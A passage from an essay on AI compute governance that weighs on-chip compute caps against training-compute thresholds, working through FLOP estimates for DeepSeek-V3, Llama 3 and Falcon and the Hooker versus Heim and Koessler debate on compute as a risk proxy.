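A chip's meter includes this work automatically, which is an advantage over a training threshold. However, the total doesn't distinguish between millions of routine questions and one long, dangerous project. It also restricts making a model much more than using one. Take a group with 1,000 H100s capped at 10^21 FLOP each. Its total of 10^24 FLOP is less than a third of what DeepSeek-V3 took to train. But the group could download DeepSeek-V3, which is freely available, and run it. Each token takes about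 two FLOP for each of the 37 billion active parameters, leaving aside attention:

10^24 ÷ (2 × 37 billion) ≈ 13.5 trillion tokens

That is almost as much text as the developers used to train the model.

A popular model can easily use more computation after training than during it. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as processing one for a user, so the two totals are equal once the model has processed three times as many tokens for users as it was trained on. For DeepSeek-V3, that is about 44 trillion tokens. Under a cap on all use, a company with many users would have a reason to train a smaller model for longer, because each answer would then use less of the allowance.

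Reinforcement learning makes training harder to separate from use. The model generates many attempts at a problem, and the developer trains it to favor the ones that scored well. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts of equal length and the developer trains on the best four. If generating one attempt takes F operations and training on one takes 3F, generation takes 16F and training takes 12F. More than half of the work would look like ordinary use of a model.

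In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used in pre-training, the first and largest stage, because later stages usually added about 1%, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. That advice predates the heavy use of reinforcement learning in reasoning models. If a developer used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, counting only pre-training would miss half of the total. An on-chip counter would include both stages without having to distinguish them.

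### Compute as a proxy for capability

Even an up-to-date cap is useful only if computation is related to danger. Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argues that the relationship is too uncertain and changes too fast to support a fixed threshold. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker also points out that Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms the older Falcon 180B, with 180 billion.

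These comparisons are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they seem, because they compare parameters instead of compute. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. At six FLOP per parameter per token, Llama took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon about 3.8 × 10^24. Falcon has more than twenty times as many parameters but used only about five times as much compute. Llama still performed better with less compute, which supports Hooker's point, though less strongly than the parameter counts suggest.

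Hooker also objects that nobody has justified the thresholds in the law. By mid-2024, one biological model had exceeded the executive order's threshold for such models by a factor of six without clearly posing more risk than earlier ones. Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with ones set at a percentile of each year's models, and combine compute with other measures in a risk index.

Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction error, lower error tends to mean greater ability, and greater ability tends to mean greater risk, but each link is imperfect. They still defend thresholds because a regulator can estimate compute before training starts and check it without seeing the model, and because a developer cannot easily reduce it without making the model worse. They think Hooker overlooks that existing laws use compute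 as an initial filter to decide which models deserve closer examination.

Later publications have mostly settled on that narrower role. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises against using training compute alone and says it may work best as a cheap first screen. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds, arguing that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) still criticizes them, arguing that a single number misses harmful systems below the line and catches large ones unrelated to weapons. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) still found a clear lack of consensus among researchers.

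A first screen also becomes less selective over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and that 81 will exceed 10^26. Under a reporting rule, this means more paperwork for developers and regulators, but a cap that stopped every fleet at 10^26 would halt dozens of projects, many of which would probably produce models no more capable than those already in use.

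Heim and Koessler's defense of thresholds gives little support to a cap of that kind. They argue that the cruder the proxy, the less burdensome and easier to reverse the requirement should be. That principle supports a duty to notify a regulator, but not a chip that stops working. They allow precautions based on compute, provided that the regulator can lift them if an evaluation shows they were unnecessary. A renewable license could meet that condition if the evaluation came quickly enough, but a lifetime cap could not, because nobody can raise it.
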